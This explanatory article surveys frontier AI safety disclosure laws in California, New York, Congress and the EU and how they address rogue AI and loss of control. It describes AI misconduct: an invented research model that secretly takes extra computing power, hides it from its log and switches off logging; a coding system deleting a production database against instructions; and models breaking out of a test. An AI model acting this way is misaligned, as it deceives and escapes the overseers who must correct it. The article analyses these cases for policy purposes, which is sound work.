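# Rogue AI in frontier safety disclosure rules: what developers must say about loss of control, and what it is worth

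## What is a rogue-AI scenario, and how did companies come to be asked about it?

Rogue AI is the everyday name for an artificial intelligence system that acts against its developer's wishes or outside its developer's control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, traces the worry about such systems back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to explain how they assess and manage the risk that a model escapes human control.

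The everyday name "rogue AI" covers two technical ideas. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Either can occur without the other. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system may stay under control if its developer uses strong enough safety measures. People can also lose control without a misaligned model, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer check them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines oversight. Rogue AI is a form of active loss of control.

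Misalignment can arise without malice because developers do not write a model's aims into it as code. They train it on examples and feedback, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Sometimes the developer rewards a poor stand-in for what it wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

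### Who acts, and where the model is working

In a case of misuse, a person asks a model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the model gives it. Developers usually guard against this by training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting who may use it. When the harmful action starts with the model, there is no malicious user to block, so the developer needs misalignment safeguards, which monitor and restrain the model itself. The two cases can overlap because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

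The difference also affects what counts as evidence. For misuse, it is mostly enough to know what a model can do, because somebody will eventually ask it to. Bengio and colleagues hold that active loss of control requires the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives the model the opportunity. The evidence so far is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep running), and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the findings lean towards the risk but come from artificial tests, not that the risk is small. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is not an assessment of today's models.

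Where a model is deployed matters as much as who initiates the harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and the pursuit of misaligned goals. A publicly sold chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the same underlying model may be able to change experimental code and launch training runs inside the company, where staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

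Outsiders also learn about an internal model only when the company chooses to release information. Customers complain about public models, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but none of these groups can see an internal one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

### A model that does research inside its own company

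Most of the debate is about a misaligned model doing AI research inside a company, out of public view. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) still describes the automation of research inside AI companies as a leading hypothesised route to loss of control. The example below is invented, but its steps follow the argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

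While a company is still planning a large training run, it could tell a government agency what it intends to build and why it thinks the run is safe. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommends this.

During training, the model learns to pursue good experimental scores rather than good research. The company's tests miss this flaw, and the company gives the model access to its code and computers. Stix and colleagues would have the company make a disclosure at this point, before internal use begins. The company would write the kind of report that developers now publish at release and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

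Then the model breaks its engineers' instruction to stay within a fixed allotment of computing power. More computing power would improve its scores, so it takes more and leaves this out of its log. Stix and colleagues call the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming", and stress that it requires neither a desire for power nor a fear of shutdown. Extra resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any long task, so a system that is good at long tasks may come to seek them whatever its final goal. Researchers call this hypothesis instrumental convergence. Suppose the company must also send a regulator periodic summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and one is due that month. The company will report honestly, but it will omit the extra computing power because it doesn't know the model took it.

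The harm grows because the model's work feeds into its successor. Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation of how much automation could speed up progress. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, meaning that a year later a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If an automated researcher raised that gain to ninefold a year, the company would make what is now a year's progress in six months, since a ninefold gain over a year is a threefold gain every six months. New models would replace old ones sooner, and people would have less time to examine each one. A model that had skewed the company's safety research could leave its successors with the same fault.

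Eventually an engineer compares the log with the electricity bill. The company now has an event to report. The British paper recommended reporting near misses as well as harm, whether or not the system had been publicly released. If nobody had looked at the bill, the public would first have heard of the model on the day it went on sale, from a document the company wrote without knowing what had happened.

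That makes five occasions for disclosure, and the company could have reported the model's misbehavior only in the incident report. In the other four disclosures, it could at most have described how it would detect misbehavior, by saying which tests it ran, who read the logs, and how much access the model had. Much of the information required under the new laws is about such checks. Its value depends on whether the checks would catch a model that hides what it does.

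### How much control has to go?

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), existing work on loss of control often leaves "control" undefined. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, tried to define loss of control by collecting what people describe when they discuss it. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes stopping the system from doing more of it. They used these two axes to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

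Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Their example is a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. Their example, from Kalra and Boudreaux, is a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people pull the affected systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

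If a rule only told companies to report on "loss of control", it would be unclear whether the deleted database counted. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the user of the coding system had plainly failed to direct it. But Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and in this case it was simple. The case of the locked-out administrators meets both definitions, but it calls for an emergency call within hours, whereas the deleted database calls for an entry in a fault log. Nobody could file or read a report after extinction, so a rule can only work beforehand, by making companies explain why they think extinction will not happen.

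Stix and colleagues would not count deviations as loss of control. They borrow a threshold from an American homeland-security assessment, a loss of about $1.4 billion in today's money, and find that all 12 scenarios meet it, eight as bounded loss of control and four as strict. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, urges lawmakers to distinguish the three degrees, because a rule that treats them alike invites overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for serious ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also reserves the term for catastrophic cases. Definitions still differ, however. Uuk and colleagues describe bounded loss of control as low in persistence, whereas Apollo's researchers call it difficult to contain.

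The narrow reading has a cost for disclosure, and the way Apollo's researchers measured their axes makes it visible. They turn an estimate of economic loss into a score out of 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The $1.4 billion threshold comes out at 62, and the mildest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, at about 71. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario lands on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. The research model that quietly takes computing power and edits its log is of the mild kind. It has cost its company almost nothing so far, so it counts as a deviation just when a warning would be most useful. Stix and colleagues partly concede this, calling loss of control a "creeping problem" whose beginning is hard to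 date and allowing that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

### Four kinds of document

Developers write four main kinds of document about these risks.

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Before the models it will apply to, with later revisions | The public, regulators and the developer's own staff |
| System card (in the laws, a transparency report or model report) | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | When it releases a model | Users, researchers, the public and regulators |
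| Risk report | The developer | At intervals, or when a new model changes the picture | The public if the developer publishes it, otherwise regulators or chosen reviewers |
| Incident report | The developer | After a harmful event or a near miss | A government body; the public may see an outline |

A safety framework is a set of promises about future models. Most frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add further safeguards, and many also list conditions under which the developer would stop. A system card describes what one model can do, which tests the developer ran and what protections it added.

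The risk report is the least familiar of the four. In it, the developer argues for a conclusion about how likely its models are to cause catastrophe, and a reader can check the reasoning as well as the results. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the newsletter author miclchen writes that the simplest such argument is that the model lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require, which gets harder to sustain as models improve. California requires developers to regularly send the state a similar but confidential document, which summarizes the risks from internal use.

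### From voluntary policies to statutes

The safety framework began as a voluntary practice. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it held on 1 and 2 November 2023, and in October it issued *Emerging Processes* as a guide to what a good policy might contain. *Emerging Processes* already outlined much of the later law. It recommended setting risk thresholds in advance, preparing to pause if a model crossed one without the agreed safeguards, testing for "lack of controllability", and treating internal use as a separate stage of deployment. The government presented these as options and wrote that it was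 not mandating any particular combination.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Their coverage of rogue AI was uneven. Google DeepMind listed misalignment among its threat models, and Naver and xAI listed loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic covered related dangers such as automated AI research or self-replication. For Meta and G42, METR listed only threat models involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but while the practice was voluntary, each could decide whether to address rogue AI at all.

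The California governor's veto of an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, led to a 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy that mentioned loss of control. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August that year, three weeks after it published its code of practice. On 29 September, California's governor signed SB 53, the first of the American statutes. Both the European code and SB 53 name loss of control. Ten of the twelve voluntary policies had not explicitly named it, going by METR's list of their threat models.

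## What do American laws require developers to say about loss of control?

California's statute came first, and later American bills borrow much of its wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists loss of control in its opening findings, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as a danger that advanced systems could pose if developers build them carelessly. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the disclosure duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

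### When evading control counts as a catastrophic risk

The duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which is narrower in the act than in ordinary speech. A risk qualifies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
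- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

A rogue model could meet the last condition without evading anyone, for example by carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack on a bank.

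SB 53 applies its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion to all three kinds of conduct, including evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's early guide to the act, *California’s SB 53*, instead lists evading control as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The coding system that wiped a production database disobeyed its user, but the loss was far below $1 billion. Apollo Research's team used a slightly higher figure, $1.4 billion, to separate loss of control from deviation, so the two definitions exclude mostly the same smaller failures.

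However, the threshold applies to harm that could follow, so a company may have to consider even a small failure. The hypothetical research model's theft of computing power cost almost nothing, but if the same behaviour in a more capable successor could lead to a billion-dollar incident, the theft is evidence about a catastrophic risk, and the company's assessment should address it.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up slowly, including most passive loss of control. No single incident would meet the threshold, and the model would not have "evaded" anything, since people gave the control away. The act also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares, however large, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

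SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a sensible person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. Developers therefore do not have to account for dangers that nobody could have imagined, or for remote ones. These limits make little difference for biological weapons, because experts broadly agree on how a model might help someone build one. They matter more for rogue AI, because the evidence is thin enough for a developer to conclude sincerely that its current model poses no material risk of an escape that causes a billion dollars in damage. The developer makes that judgment in the first instance, but it cannot skip the subject, because its published framework must explain how it reaches such conclusions.

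### Ten topics and no standard for the answers

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, and must also implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds that show whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
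3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, including what prompts a revision;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) against unauthorised change or transfer;
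8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, California's term for the events that a developer must report to the state;
9. running the internal governance that puts all this into practice;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The tenth topic deals most directly with rogue AI. It covers the case that most worries researchers, a model working inside its own company, and applies before any release. It also brings in the model's propensities. The thresholds in the second topic concern capabilities, so a developer could address them fully without discussing whether its model tends to deceive anyone. Under the tenth topic, the developer would struggle to explain how it manages a model that circumvents oversight without saying something about what the model is inclined to do or how it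 would detect the behavior.

The fourth topic also covers internal use, but only "extensive" use, which the act doesn't define. Fifty engineers trying out a model for a week might not count, while several thousand copies of the model running experiments day and night surely would. In cases between these, the company has to decide for itself when a review is due, and its framework is the place to explain how it decides.

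None of the ten topics comes with a standard that the answer must meet. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

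Suppose two companies address the tenth topic. One writes that a separate monitoring system reads every action its internal models take, that staff review each alert within a day, and that it will suspend internal use if a model evades the monitor in more than a stated share of trial attacks. The other writes that it considers the risk of circumvented oversight as part of its governance process and applies safeguards as appropriate. Both have described an approach. An outsider could check whether the first company does what it wrote, but the second company's answer gives them almost nothing to check.

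The duty to comply may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A company that breaks a precise promise in its framework has broken the law, but a vague promise is hard to break, so a developer's lawyers have reason to prefer one. The California Legislature was relying on public scrutiny to discourage this. In its findings, it expected transparency to advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", which assumes that readers will compare frameworks and think worse of a company that says little of substance.

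A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken or delete a commitment on internal monitoring up to a month before disclosing and explaining the change.

### What goes to the public, and what goes to the state

The published framework is general. Companies provide information about a particular model in one of two ways, depending on whether they have deployed it. Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Deployment does not include a company's use of its own model, or making the model available to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

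A frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages and output formats, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns risk. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

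These summaries cover assessments made under the company's own framework. If the framework includes a test of whether a model can evade monitoring, the public should see a summary of the result. A framework that omits this test may leave no result to summarise.

A large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it has chosen "another reasonable schedule." Companies file them through a portal that also accepts reports of critical safety incidents, as described on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

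The loose phrase "any assessment" requires the developer to summarise whatever assessments exist, but does not list questions that an assessment must answer. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise, though this would be awkward if its framework had promised one.

Only personnel with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from California's Public Records Act, the law that lets citizens request government documents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill included internal-use assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns. The legislature's stated reason for secrecy is that the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason has some merit, because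 a description of how a company monitors its models can also reveal gaps in that monitoring, which thieves or foreign agencies would want to know about. But outsiders cannot examine internal models themselves, so they have no substitute for the withheld summaries.

It is also unclear what the office does with the internal-use summaries it receives. SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports that developers file and, from 2027, to publish an annual report that combines them without naming companies. The law does not require the office to review the summaries, and the annual report does not cover them.

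### False statements, honest mistakes and redactions

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so a blog post or an executive's interview could break it.

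The ban on false or misleading statements uses the same narrow definition of catastrophic risk. If an executive falsely claims that the company's model has never disobeyed an instruction, the claim breaks the ban only if it bears materially on a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage or, for a large developer, on compliance with its framework. Saying nothing does not break the ban, but leaving a crucial fact out of a statement can make it misleading.

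A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. In the invented case of the research model that hid its use of computing power, the company acted in good faith, because it didn't know anything was wrong when it told its regulator that nothing was. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on the company's checks. A company that had compared the model's log with an independent record of computer use could defend its statement far more easily than one that had relied on the log alone. This reasonableness requirement may be the closest SB 53 comes to a standard for monitoring, and it would apply only after something had gone wrong and the attorney general had sued.

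Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as they can without compromising what it protects, and keep the full text for five years. Readers will usually be able to tell that a passage on monitoring is missing, but will find it harder to judge how much the omission matters.

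### Three months inside a company

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to its research staff the same day. The model writes code, launches experiments and can access most of the company's computers. The company judges the risk that the model will circumvent oversight to be low. In April an engineer discovers that the model has switched off the logging on one of its tasks. The company restores the log, decides that the event has not materially increased catastrophic risk, and keeps using the model. On 31 May it retires the model for a better one, without ever having released it.

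| Fact | What the public learns | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|
| The company's general approach to internal use | The framework describes it | The same |
| The model exists | Nothing | Something, if the company mentions the model in its summary |
| The company judged the risk low | Nothing | A summary of the assessment, by default within the three-monthly cycle |
| The model could reach most of the company's computers | Nothing | Only what the company chooses to include |
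| The model switched off a log | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company treats it as a critical safety incident or puts it in the summary |
| The company never tested whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |

If the company had released the model in June, the public would have received a system card summarizing the risk assessments and their results. The card might have included the log, since some developers describe such episodes at length, though SB 53 does not mention them. If the company had arranged to report every six months, it could have retired the model before the state received its first summary.

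An employee could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. These reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act. In this example, the engineer who found the disabled log would also need reasonable cause to believe that it pointed to such a danger or breach.

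The problem in the bottom row of the table is the hardest to fix through disclosure. The company can send the state a full and truthful summary of what it assessed, but a reader who doesn't know which tests were possible will not notice the one the company left out.

### New York, Illinois and the states that tried

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. According to a Future of Privacy Forum comparison written before the governor's decision, RAISE would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whereas California's SB 53 forbids no deployment. RAISE would have covered companies based on what they spent on computing power (over $100 million) rather than what they earned. It also defined the relevant harm more narrowly, as a probable consequence of the developer's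 activities that the developer could reasonably have prevented. SB 53, by contrast, required public transparency reports and protected whistleblowers.

New York amended the act, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Comparisons written in 2025, including that one, therefore describe a bill rather than the law developers will have to follow. The amendments brought New York closer to California's model of published frameworks and reports to the state. Illinois has added a third statute, SB 315.

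Small differences between such laws can change what a company has to disclose. If one state counted an escape as catastrophic only when it caused more than a billion dollars in damage, and another set no minimum, an escape that caused less damage would require a public explanation only in the second state. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, raised a related concern that states could define AI products differently and leave developers uncertain of their duties (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

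One attempt failed in Utah, where Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that used California's computing threshold and would have required developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the bill.

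### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier disclosure law by early December 2026. The bill closest to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July. Its definition of a critical safety incident follows California's almost word for word, except that loss of control would count even if no one died or was injured (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

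The bill's provisions on frameworks differ more sharply from California's. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set a 180-day deadline for rules on the minimum requirements that frameworks must meet. A federal official could then decide that "we apply safeguards as appropriate" is not an adequate answer on internal use. California's attorney general can pursue a company that publishes no framework, lies about it or breaks it, but has no such minimum to enforce.

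Minimum standards also have drawbacks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can produce "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet but do not exceed. He was discussing a different bill, but the objection fits this one better, because if frameworks must describe three kinds of monitoring, companies may well describe only those three. However, the companies with the emptiest frameworks, about which readers now learn least, would have to improve them.

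The FRONTIER Act would also go beyond disclosure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would require independent audits as well, a plan OpenAI has endorsed, as CBS News reported in September in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

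Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That would bring the law closer to covering the scenario in which a flawed research model passes its flaw on. Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

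Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill's main provision would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

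California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a full shutdown capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to openly released models. SB 53 dropped the requirement. A developer in California must now describe how it manages a model that circumvents oversight, but it need not show that it could switch the model off.

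By mid-November Lieu was planning to push his bill in the next Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate Senate proposal with a similar name. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked on 16 September for unanimous consent to advance it, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

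### Could Washington displace the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", it. So far the federal government has mostly tried to override state AI laws without a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

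A White House framework followed in March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) holds that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. The executive order can still pressure states through lawsuits and grants, and the letter to Utah suggests that this pressure can work before a bill becomes law. As of December, however, none of these measures had relieved a developer of its duties under SB 53.

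Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what frontier disclosure laws contain. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaces this ban with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

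Deciding which law is more protective may be difficult. The federal bill would set minimum contents for a framework, while California sets none. But California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If the final federal text has no equivalent, someone will have to decide whether to compare the two laws duty by duty or as wholes. A duty-by-duty comparison would preserve California's summaries, but comparing the laws as wholes might eliminate them along with the state's weaker framework rules. The state would then lose its only routine report on models that nobody outside the company can see.

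The November elections made a federal law that sets minimum standards more likely than one that limits what states can require, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers. But they do not hold the White House, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At the December panel, Schruers asked for one harmonised national approach. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest existing state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed a proposal to freeze state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

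## What does the European Union require, and how does it differ?

The European Union regulates the same danger through a statute, the AI Act, and a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models and try to make them fail, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union's market and can spread at scale. The threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says 5 to 15 companies worldwide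 are above it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these general duties into specific tasks. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments and specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must analyse: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

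### What a signature commits a company to

Developers covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission will focus on whether the signatory adheres to the Code. But adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory that follows the Code has broken the Act.

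A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Signatories can also withdraw from the commitment at any time, and if the Commission updates the text, each company decides whether to sign the new version. A company that withdrew would lose the lighter supervision but would still have its duties under Article 55.

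The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories to all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers loss of control. Meta did not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, appears on the Commission's list.

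### A definition without a body count

The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. If engineers could still switch a model off but it undermined their attempts to retrain it, they would have lost the ability to modify it. The word "reliably" means the definition also covers partial failures, since a shutdown command that works only most of the time is not reliable.

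Unlike California's, the definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. However, the Act defines systemic risk as requiring a significant impact, which sets some minimum. The coding system that wiped a production database probably falls short of that, unless the same fault could do much more damage elsewhere.

Samwald and colleagues list ways the risk may arise, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and a model "autonomously creating or improving" other AI systems. The last covers automated AI research even when no model evades anyone. It's less clear whether the Code covers passive loss of control, in which people give control away. The definition applies regardless of why people lost control, but nearly all the listed causes are things a model does or tends to do.

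The Code also requires a signatory to analyse loss of control even if it considers the danger remote. The signatory may still conclude that the risk is acceptable, but it must explain its reasoning to the regulator. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer decides for itself whether an escape is a foreseeable and material risk of its model.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

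Signatories look for three sources of risk: a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do. Those most relevant to loss of control are working autonomously, planning over long periods, recognising a test, evading oversight, copying itself and automating AI research. Propensities are what it tends to do. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests), harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. Affordances are what its situation allows, which depends on factors such as its access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure, and how closely people supervise it.

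These correspond to the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. In the invented case of the research model, the model could alter its own log, it was inclined to put experimental scores above instructions, and the company had given it access to the computers. The company could withdraw that access in an afternoon. Changing the model's inclinations would require more training, which might not work.

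The three sources do not have equal weight later in the process. A signatory must define its risk tiers by capabilities, but adding propensities is optional. A company that finds its new model deceives people more often than the last one could therefore keep it in the same tier, although it would have to describe the model's propensities in its report to the regulator.

### From a scenario to a Model Report

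METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the company's framework might look like if it wanted to sell its research model in Europe. METR wrote the template in the voice of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code. METR cautions that the Code does not prescribe the template's risk tiers and that their safeguards may not be sufficient.

The company starts by writing scenarios in which people lose control of the model. The Code requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". One useful scenario would have the model take computing power while doing research, hide this from its log, and pass the same fault on to its successor.

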